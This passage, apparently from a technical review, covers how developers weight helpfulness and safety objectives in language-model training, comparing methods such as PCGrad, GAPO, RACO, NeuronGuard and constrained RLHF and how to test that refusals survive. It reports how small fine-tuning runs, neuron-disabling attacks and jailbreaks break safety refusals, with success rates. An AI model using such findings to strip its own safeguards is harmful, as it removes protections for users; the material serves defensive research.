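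Kurin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without tuning the weights. They summed the losses with equal weights and used standard techniques against overfitting, such as weight decay and early stopping. No specialised method consistently did better than this plain sum on three image benchmarks and a set of simulated robot tasks. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data when there were 40 facial attributes to recognise. One run on 50 robot tasks took 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

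The two groups explain the earlier successes differently. Kurin and colleagues think the specialised methods reduce overfitting, partly by stopping before they minimise the total loss. Xin and colleagues think the methods pick different points on the same front, and that earlier comparisons used poorly tuned baselines. They found that searching only three widely spaced learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed. A small gain over such a baseline could therefore come from a lucky learning rate, even if each experiment used several seeds.

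This evidence comes from translation, vision and robot control. Neither group tested preference training, where the data for one objective can directly contradict the data for another. Kurin and colleagues accept that the plain sum may do worse in settings they didn't try.

### What a weighted sum can miss

When every loss is convex, each point on the Pareto front can be reached by minimising some weighted sum of the losses, so no other method can beat a well-chosen sum trained to completion. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 analysis by Yuzheng Hu and others, which found that weighted sums can't reach some balanced trade-offs.

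Suppose three models are possible, with helpfulness and safety scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If the weights sum to 1, the balanced model always scores 0.4 and one of the extreme models always scores at least 0.5, so a weighted sum never selects the balanced one. The problem is smaller when training maximises average rewards, because a language model can mix behaviours. A model that behaved like each extreme half the time would average (0.5, 0.5). However, an average safety score of 0.5 could mean complying with half of all dangerous requests.

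Finding good weights also takes a lot of compute. With five objectives and five settings for each of the four relative weights, a full search takes 625 runs. An adaptive method that gets a reasonable balance in one run may take less compute, even if each step takes several times as long. Xin and colleagues' results don't rule out this use, although they show that the balance may not be the one the developer wants.

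Yu and colleagues never argued that conflict alone was harmful. The sum of the gradients is still the right direction for lowering the total loss. They expect harm when conflicting gradients also differ greatly in length and the loss curves sharply, so that a normal-sized step overestimates the gain for the dominant objective and underestimates the damage to the other. They prove that a PCGrad step then lowers the total loss at least as much as a plain step, provided that the learning rate is large enough. One condition concerns the angle φ between the gradients:

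$$\cos\varphi\;\le\;-\frac{2\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2+\|g_2\|^2}$$

In the running example, the cosine is −0.89 and the right-hand side is −0.93, so the theorem gives no guarantee. If the safety gradient were half as long, the right-hand side would be −0.60 and this condition would hold. A team can check the condition on a few batches before deciding to compute separate gradients throughout a run.

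### Equalising gradients in reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues adapted MGDA to language models in a method called GAPO. MGDA lets the objective with the smallest gradient dominate, even though that objective often needs the least further training. GAPO therefore divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p before finding the shortest weighted average.

With only two objectives, GAPO moves in the same direction as Nash-MTL when p is 1, because both gradients then have the same length and their shortest average always gives them equal weight. When p is 2 and the two gradients conflict, GAPO moves in the same direction as PCGrad.

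Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO and two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. To save memory, they compared gradients only in the model's last layer. The table shows the results on prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
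| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Adaptive reward weights | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

GAPO improved on MGDA in both scores, so making the gradients comparable in length seems to help. But about one answer in six was still harmful, and the scores come from the same reward models that GAPO trained on. GPT-4o also rated the version with p = 1 highly on both qualities when judging answers to separate prompts.

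A second version, P-GAPO, multiplies the equal-length gradients by the developer's weights. It did better than a weighted sum of rewards when helpfulness had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Both methods take weighted sums, but on different scales, so a weight of 0.4 doesn't have the same effect in each. Testing more closely spaced reward weights would show whether a weighted sum of rewards can reach the same trade-offs as P-GAPO.

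### Conflict-averse preference training

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies CAGrad to DPO. Its method, RACO, gives each objective its own DPO loss and its own label for the better answer in each pair. In 60% of the pairs in a dataset of summaries, the better summary was the longer one, so quality and brevity favoured opposite answers.

When two objectives prefer different responses in a pair, their gradients on that pair are exactly opposite at the start of DPO. With equal weights these gradients cancel, and the model learns only from the pairs on which the objectives agree. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the contested pairs push the model towards the favoured objective with a net weight of 0.6. No method can improve both objectives on a single contested pair, so any joint improvement has to come from the rest of the data or from what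 different pairs have in common.

RACO replaces CAGrad's average gradient with the developer's weighted sum, g₀, and adds a correction of length c‖g₀‖. In a test with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, ordinary CAGrad put a large part of this correction on the objective weighted 0.2. Chen and colleagues therefore cap each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the developer gave it. The cap improved results most when the developer's weights were very unequal.

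The cap is weaker than it looks because RACO rescales the correction to its full length afterwards, so only the ratio of the capped weights matters. Suppose CAGrad gives correction weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Capping changes the correction weights to 0.3 and 0.2, so the less important objective still gets 40% of the correction. If one objective has all the correction weight, capping has no effect. This happens in the running example when helpfulness has a weight of 0.8, safety has 0.2 and c is 0.4.

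Chen and colleagues tested RACO on safety by training Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 billion parameters on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. GPT-5.1 compared the answers with those of two baselines, including DPO with a plain weighted loss, and gave priority to harmlessness. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons in each of the eight pairings of model and baseline. With a helpfulness weight of 0.2, its lowest win rate was 43%.

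This pattern arises because RACO supports whichever objective the weighted sum neglects. The correction helps to preserve safety when its weight is low, but takes some of the update away from it when its weight is high. In the high-weight case, Chen and colleagues report slightly lower harmlessness and much higher helpfulness than with methods that mostly maximise harmlessness. A developer who sets a harmlessness weight of 0.8 because safety matters most may not want that trade-off. Chen and colleagues also chose c separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, so RACO adds another setting to tune.

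### Nine algorithms on the same models

Lu and Jiang compared four ways of combining gradients (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) with five ways of combining rewards. The best method depended heavily on the model.

On mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell from its peak under all four gradient methods, while answers became shorter and clearer. MGDA did worst, losing 42 percentage points, compared with 14 for the plain weighted sum. Clarity and conciseness are easy to learn, so their gradients may have become small early, which would have given them most of MGDA's weight. With Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, all four gradient methods improved the three objectives together, while the plain sum lost 20 points of accuracy.

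The instruction-following test, in which helpfulness is just a word count, shows how differently the methods can divide their effort.

| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| MGDA | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| GradNorm | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| FAMO | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

MGDA and FAMO nearly maximised the two rewards that depend only on length, but left instruction following close to its starting level of about 0.50. None of the four methods improved instruction following more than the plain sum did. Balancing the rate of improvement across objectives can be the wrong goal if the hardest objective is the one that matters, as it often is with a safeguard.

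Lu and Jiang measured the cosine between each pair of objectives' gradients during training and found that it was mostly at or above zero, moving towards zero as training went on. PCGrad, which they didn't test, would therefore seldom have changed the update. When gradients don't conflict, a small enough step along their plain sum should improve every objective, but accuracy still declined in many runs. The cosines gave little indication of this decline, and the covariance between each reward and the combined score didn't reveal it either.

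Objectives can conflict even when the measured cosine between their gradients is near zero, because gradients from a single batch are very noisy. If the noise in each gradient is independent and three times as long as the true signal, a true cosine of −0.5 shows up as −0.05. Averaging over many batches, with separate batches for each objective as in the noise-level comparisons of Ma and colleagues, gives a more reliable measurement.

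Lu and Jiang suggest that the difference between models comes from the shape of the combined objective. Their analysis implies that training can stall at a solution that favours easy objectives when the model gives the best answer a very low probability. This remains untested because the quantities in the analysis would take too much compute to calculate for a real model. For now, a team has to try these methods on its own model and compare them with a plain weighted sum that gets the same compute. If computing separate gradients doubles the time per step, the plain sum should get two runs, with different weights, for each run of the other method.

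## Protecting safeguards and testing whether they held

Developers have four main ways to protect a safeguard when other loss weights change. They can add safety data or raise its weight, penalise changes in how the model answers safety prompts, remove the part of each update that would harm safety, or constrain training to keep harm below a set limit. Each method can reduce task performance or cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests.

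### Adding safety data or raising its weight

A small amount of safety data can repair a broken safeguard. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training on 100 harmless examples broke the refusals of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, and training on 10 safety examples then brought harmful answers back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. The repair mostly left general ability intact, although one Llama model lost 10.6 points on a test of yes-or-no questions. The knowledge and reasoning tests would not show whether the repaired models refused harmless requests.

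Safety data helped much less when it came first. Two versions of Llama 3.1 had extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000, and neither gave any harmful answers at first. After training on 100 harmless examples, their harmful-answer rates were 85.7% and 59.6% respectively, compared with 75.4% for the model without the extra safety training.

Mixing safety data into the training run can also fail. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of using a small set of alignment examples while a model learns something else. In one test, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice. Such narrow training often makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics too, so they tried to confine the bad behaviour to medicine using about 300 examples of good answers on other subjects.

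In the other test, a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters was trained to find greatest common divisors. Every answer that users proposed in the data was correct, so the model learned to agree and began to confirm wrong answers too. The alignment examples showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Trains on the alignment examples alongside the task | No gain in the medical test; a larger weight improved alignment but reduced task performance |
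| KL penalty | Keeps predictions on the examples close to the original model's | Among the two best in the medical test; promising in the agreement test |
| DPO | Trains on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers | Among the two best in the medical test |
| Representation constraint | Keeps internal activity on the examples close to the original model's | Promising in the agreement test |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the alignment gradient | Best trade-off in the agreement test |
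| Safe LoRA | Projects the finished weight changes onto directions associated with earlier alignment training | Poor in both tests |
| O-LoRA | Learns the task and the alignment examples in separate sets of added parameters | Poor |

In the medical test, a judging model scored answers from 0 to 100. Answers counted as aligned if they scored at least 80, because the original model never scored lower. Plain mixing slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Results in the medical test varied little between runs. The agreement test had wide margins of error with six seeds, so gradient projection's lead there is uncertain.

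Azarbal and colleagues think that mixing fails because the model learns the examples without learning the behaviour behind them. They illustrated this with a model that had learned to colour points according to a rule and a trigger word. When they changed the rule for words about positive emotions, accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero. Adding one word from another category usually restored the right answer for that word but not for the rest of its category.

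In the agreement test, only alignment examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong answers on that topic. Weighting a narrow set of safety examples more heavily is therefore a poor substitute for examples that cover the requests the safeguard has to handle.

### A KL penalty on safety prompts

The usual KL constraint covers only the prompts in the training run, which may never trigger the safeguard. A separate penalty on a set S of safety prompts closes this gap:

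$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\mu\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here μ sets the strength of the penalty, and the reference is the original safety-trained model.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to measure this quantity. It defines the strength of a safeguard as the average log-probability the model gives to ideal answers. If the original model already produces exactly the ideal distribution, the drop in that average is the mean of log π_ref − log π over its answers, which is the KL divergence in the penalty.

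Like any KL penalty, this one has no effect until the model drifts from the original. Mixing in examples trains the model from the start towards particular answers, which the original model might never have written. This may be why the penalty did better than mixing in the same examples.

KL divergence is not very sensitive to rare failures. If we measure only whether the model refuses harmful requests, a fall in refusals from 98% to 50% gives a divergence of about 0.6 nats, but a fall from 98% to 96% gives only 0.006. A penalty that prevents a collapse in refusals can therefore still allow harmful answers to double from 2% to 4%. A larger penalty weight μ tightens the constraint but limits how well the model can learn the task, and no value of μ corrects failures that the reference model already has.

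The constrained loss that Qi and colleagues applied to the first tokens also keeps the model close to a safe reference, but it uses the fine-tuning data rather than separate safety prompts.

### Projecting updates away from safety directions

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) combines gradient projection with training that spreads a safeguard over more of the network. In each layer, a simple classifier, refitted every 200 steps, identifies the 5% of neurons whose activity best indicates a harmful request. Training switches these neurons off and teaches the model to refuse without them. The safety loss adds the refusal loss with all neurons on, the refusal loss with the selected neurons off, and the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions.

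If the task and safety gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one of them at random, corrects it as PCGrad would, and adds the other unchanged. Because it corrects only one gradient, the objective whose gradient it corrected can still get worse. In the earlier example, where the improvement directions are (1, 0) for helpfulness and (−0.6, 0.3) for safety, correcting the helpfulness gradient changes safety by +0.45, and correcting the safety gradient changes it by −0.51. The average change in safety is −0.03, halfway between the plain sum (−0.15) and PCGrad (+0.09). A team that puts the safeguard first could always correct the task gradient, but in this example that would reduce helpfulness by 0.40.

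NeuronGuard as a whole worked well against attacks. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on film-review sentiment.

| Training | Attacks that disable safety neurons | Strongest of five jailbreaks | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89% | 35% | 93% |
| SafeNeuron, an earlier defence | 22% | 7% | 87% |
| NeuronGuard | 4% | 1% | 92% |

Accuracy fell more on some tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B dropping from 65% to 58% in mathematics. The exact safety weight mattered little, as every attack's success rate stayed at or below 8% when the weight was halved or doubled. But the safety loss trains the model to give one fixed refusal to harmful requests, and nothing in that loss rewards answering harmless ones. The model could therefore learn to refuse harmless requests too, and measuring task accuracy and attack success would not reveal this.

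When Gao and colleagues chose the neurons once instead of updating the selection during training, the neuron attack's success rate rose from 4% to 29%. The parts of the network that support refusals evidently change during training.

Springer and colleagues make a broader objection to projection. They argue that an update can start at right angles to the directions on which safety depends and still turn towards them, because the gradient changes as the model moves. Suppose that parameter a improves the task, parameter b controls refusals, and the task loss is −a − kab. At a = b = 0, the gradient points only along a. After training for time t, a has grown to about t, and the gradient has a component of size kt along b. To leading order,

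$$b\approx\frac{k\,t^2}{2},\qquad \text{safety loss}\approx\frac{h\,b^2}{2}=\frac{h\,k^2\,t^4}{8}$$

where h measures how sharply safety falls as b moves. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so a check for conflict before training can miss most of it.

The proof supports only part of the objection. In this example, removing b from every update keeps b at zero however long training lasts. A fixed projection fails only if the safety direction changes during training, and NeuronGuard's result with fixed neurons makes such a change plausible. The t⁴ theorem describes training without projection, and the experiments did not test a projection defence. Fine-tuning also did not always cause damage. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on conversation summaries or mathematics with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, barely changed its harmfulness score, which went from 1.11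 to 1.10 out of 5.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* adds evidence against relying on gradients measured at the start of training. It trained Llama 3.1 on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data, and the model's harmful-answer rate still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. A team that uses projection should therefore recompute the safety gradient throughout the run, which requires an extra backward pass each time.

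### Making safety a constraint

Developers can also set a limit on harm and let training find the weight. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, called the cost. It then solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\qquad\text{with}\quad\mathbb{E}[c]\le d$$

where c is the cost of an answer and d is the limit on the average. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the limit into a weight. The model trains on r − λc, and after each batch

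$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(\mathbb{E}[c]-d)\big)$$

where α sets the speed. With d = 0 and α = 0.1, an average cost of 2 raises λ by 0.2 per update. After ten such updates from zero, one point of harm cancels two points of helpfulness. When the average cost drops below the limit, λ falls again.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that raising λ never raises the optimal model's average cost. Suppose the reference model complies with a dangerous request 90% of the time, and compliance adds one point each of reward and cost. The optimal model's odds of complying are then 9·exp((1 − λ)/β). Limiting compliance to 5% requires λ = 1.5 when β is 0.1 and λ = 3.6 when β is 0.5. A developer who sets λ by hand would have to find a new value for each β, whereas with a constraint, λ adjusts automatically.

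Real runs are less tidy. If α is small, violations continue while λ catches up, and if α is large, λ can swing up and down. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that this procedure guarantees the limit only on average over training, so the final model may break it. They use a fixed penalty instead:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[c]-d\big)$$

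If rewards lie between 0 and R and some model can meet the limit, the optimal model exceeds it by at most R/λ. A larger violation would add a penalty greater than any possible gain in reward. With rewards up to 10, guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.1 requires a λ of at least 100. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ, so this guarantee may be too loose to help. Their penalty also gives the safeguard no weight while the average is below the limit.

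*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) seeks to guarantee that the trained model meets the safety limit with a chosen probability.

All these constraints depend on the cost model's accuracy. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, the Safe RLHF cost model rated an answer to a novelist as unsafe, although the answer only said that picking a lock requires a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. Tightening a limit based on such scores would encourage over-refusal.

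### How a limit on average harm misses failures

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model whose answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, although the second answer is unsafe. The paper's method, RePO, replaces each cost c with max(c, 0), so very safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. The weight on this cost, λ, rises with every violation, up to a cap, and never falls.

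| Training of Llama-3.2-3B | Average cost | Answers with a cost of at most 0 | Answers GPT-4 judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's answers were well within the safety limit on average, but almost a quarter of them exceeded it. Fewer of RePO's answers did, with no loss of helpfulness, but GPT-4 still rated nearly a third of RePO's answers to a different set of prompts as unsafe.

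Averages can also hide severity. Suppose every answer from one model has a cost of 1, while 98% of another model's answers have a cost of 0 and 2% have a cost of 50. Both models average 1, but the worst 5% of answers average 1 for the first model and 20 for the second. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, let developers put more weight on the worst answers. With Q(q) as the cost that a share q of answers doesn't exceed, their constraint is

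$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

where κ is the required improvement over the reference model.

This formula counts improvements but ignores deterioration. If every answer from the reference model has a cost of 2, the second model above gets a credit of 1.96 under equal weights, despite its severe failures. Putting all the weight on the worst 2% would detect those failures, but a batch of 100 answers contains only about two from that range, so the estimate would be noisy. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a positive value doesn't prove lower costs throughout. In their experiments, the method produced fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF and stayed competitive in helpfulness.

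### Failures in single categories

An overall safety score can improve while one kind of harm remains common. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025) used 68 prompts in each of 66 categories to test models trained with Safe RLHF and a related method. Overall safety had improved, but most models still often gave unsafe answers in some categories, especially adult content. The only model that was safe in every category was less helpful than the model before preference training.

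Checking the starting model and the training data would not have revealed the problem in advance, because the model was not unusually weak on adult content and the data was not short of examples. Reducing the KL constraint during safety training made answers about adult content safer but less helpful. Removing 577 preference pairs (of 26,872) in which the preferred answer looked clearly less safe than the rejected one also made the model safer at the same settings, but it did not generally improve the trade-off with helpfulness.

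Averages can hide such failures. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time in each of the 66 categories. After a change in weights, the rate falls to 1% in 65 categories and rises to 60% in the last. The overall rate falls to 1.9%, so the model appears slightly safer.

Tran and colleagues also found that safety training made refusal words more likely even when the prompt was random tokens. Subtracting this bias during generation improved helpfulness and maintained safety. Random prompts are therefore an easy early check for over-refusal.

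### A test for one weight

Before starting, a team should decide how large a rise in harmful answers it would accept. It can then test a new weight in six steps:

1. Change only that weight. Start both versions from the same model and keep the data, run length and other settings the same.
2. Hold the total size of the update fixed. Suppose the coding and safety gradients have lengths 100 and 10 and are at right angles. Raising the safety coefficient from 1 to 10 lengthens the update from 100.5 to 141, so under plain gradient descent the learning rate should fall by a factor of 1.4. Adam cancels much of this change, so log the actual parameter steps and match their average length.
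3. Repeat both versions with the same set of random seeds. If the harmful-answer rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds, three seeds per version give the difference a standard error of 1.2 points, and ten give 0.7. Adding test prompts doesn't reduce this variation between training runs.
4. Compare harmful answers by category, using a judge that didn't supply the training reward. Include answers that begin with harmful text. Also test other behaviours that the weight could affect, since OpenAI had no release test for flattery before the GPT-4o update.
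5. Measure refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model that refuses everything would pass the fourth step.
6. Measure the KL divergence from the original safety-trained model at each token position, or at each noise level for a diffusion model. Use both safety prompts and ordinary ones. This profile shows where predictions moved, and the answers themselves show whether the change did harm.

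### How many prompts the test needs

Rare failures require large tests. To compare harmful-answer rates p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts per model is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a rise from 2% to 4%, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0384 = 0.058, and n is about 1,140. With the 330 prompts in Qi and colleagues' benchmark, the test would detect this doubling only about a third of the time, so finding no significant change would be weak evidence that the safeguard held.

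Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, provided that the analysis compares their answers prompt by prompt. If answers change from safe to harmful on 2.5% of prompts and from harmful to safe on 0.5%, about 590 prompts are enough to detect the net increase of 2 percentage points in harmful answers.

Testing by category requires more prompts in total. A category with no failures in 68 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 4%. With 66 categories and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, about three would appear to change by chance. After correcting for this, a team needs roughly 100 prompts per category to detect a rise from 2% to 20%. Detecting smaller rises requires a larger follow-up test of the categories that look suspicious.

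### Symptoms and likely causes

When a test finds a problem, its pattern suggests which weight to examine first.

| Symptom | Likely weighting cause |
|---|---|
| Refusals weaken as helpful answers get longer | Aggregation gives short refusals a shrinking share of the weight |
| Refusals weaken after nearly all safety prompts earn full reward | Advantages on those prompts are zero, while other updates continue |
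| The model refuses normally but complies after a harmful opening | The safety signal falls mainly on the first few tokens |
| Known safety prompts pass but new ones fail | A large weight on a small or narrow safety set |
| Average harm meets the limit, but some answers are severe | The constraint lets very safe answers offset unsafe ones |
| Overall safety rises while one category gets worse | One pooled safety score covers every category |
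| Harmful answers and useful answers both become rarer | The safety weight is too large, or the cost model penalises harmless answers |
| An image model starts to depict forbidden subjects | Reward training puts most of its weight on high noise without safety prompts or a KL penalty there |
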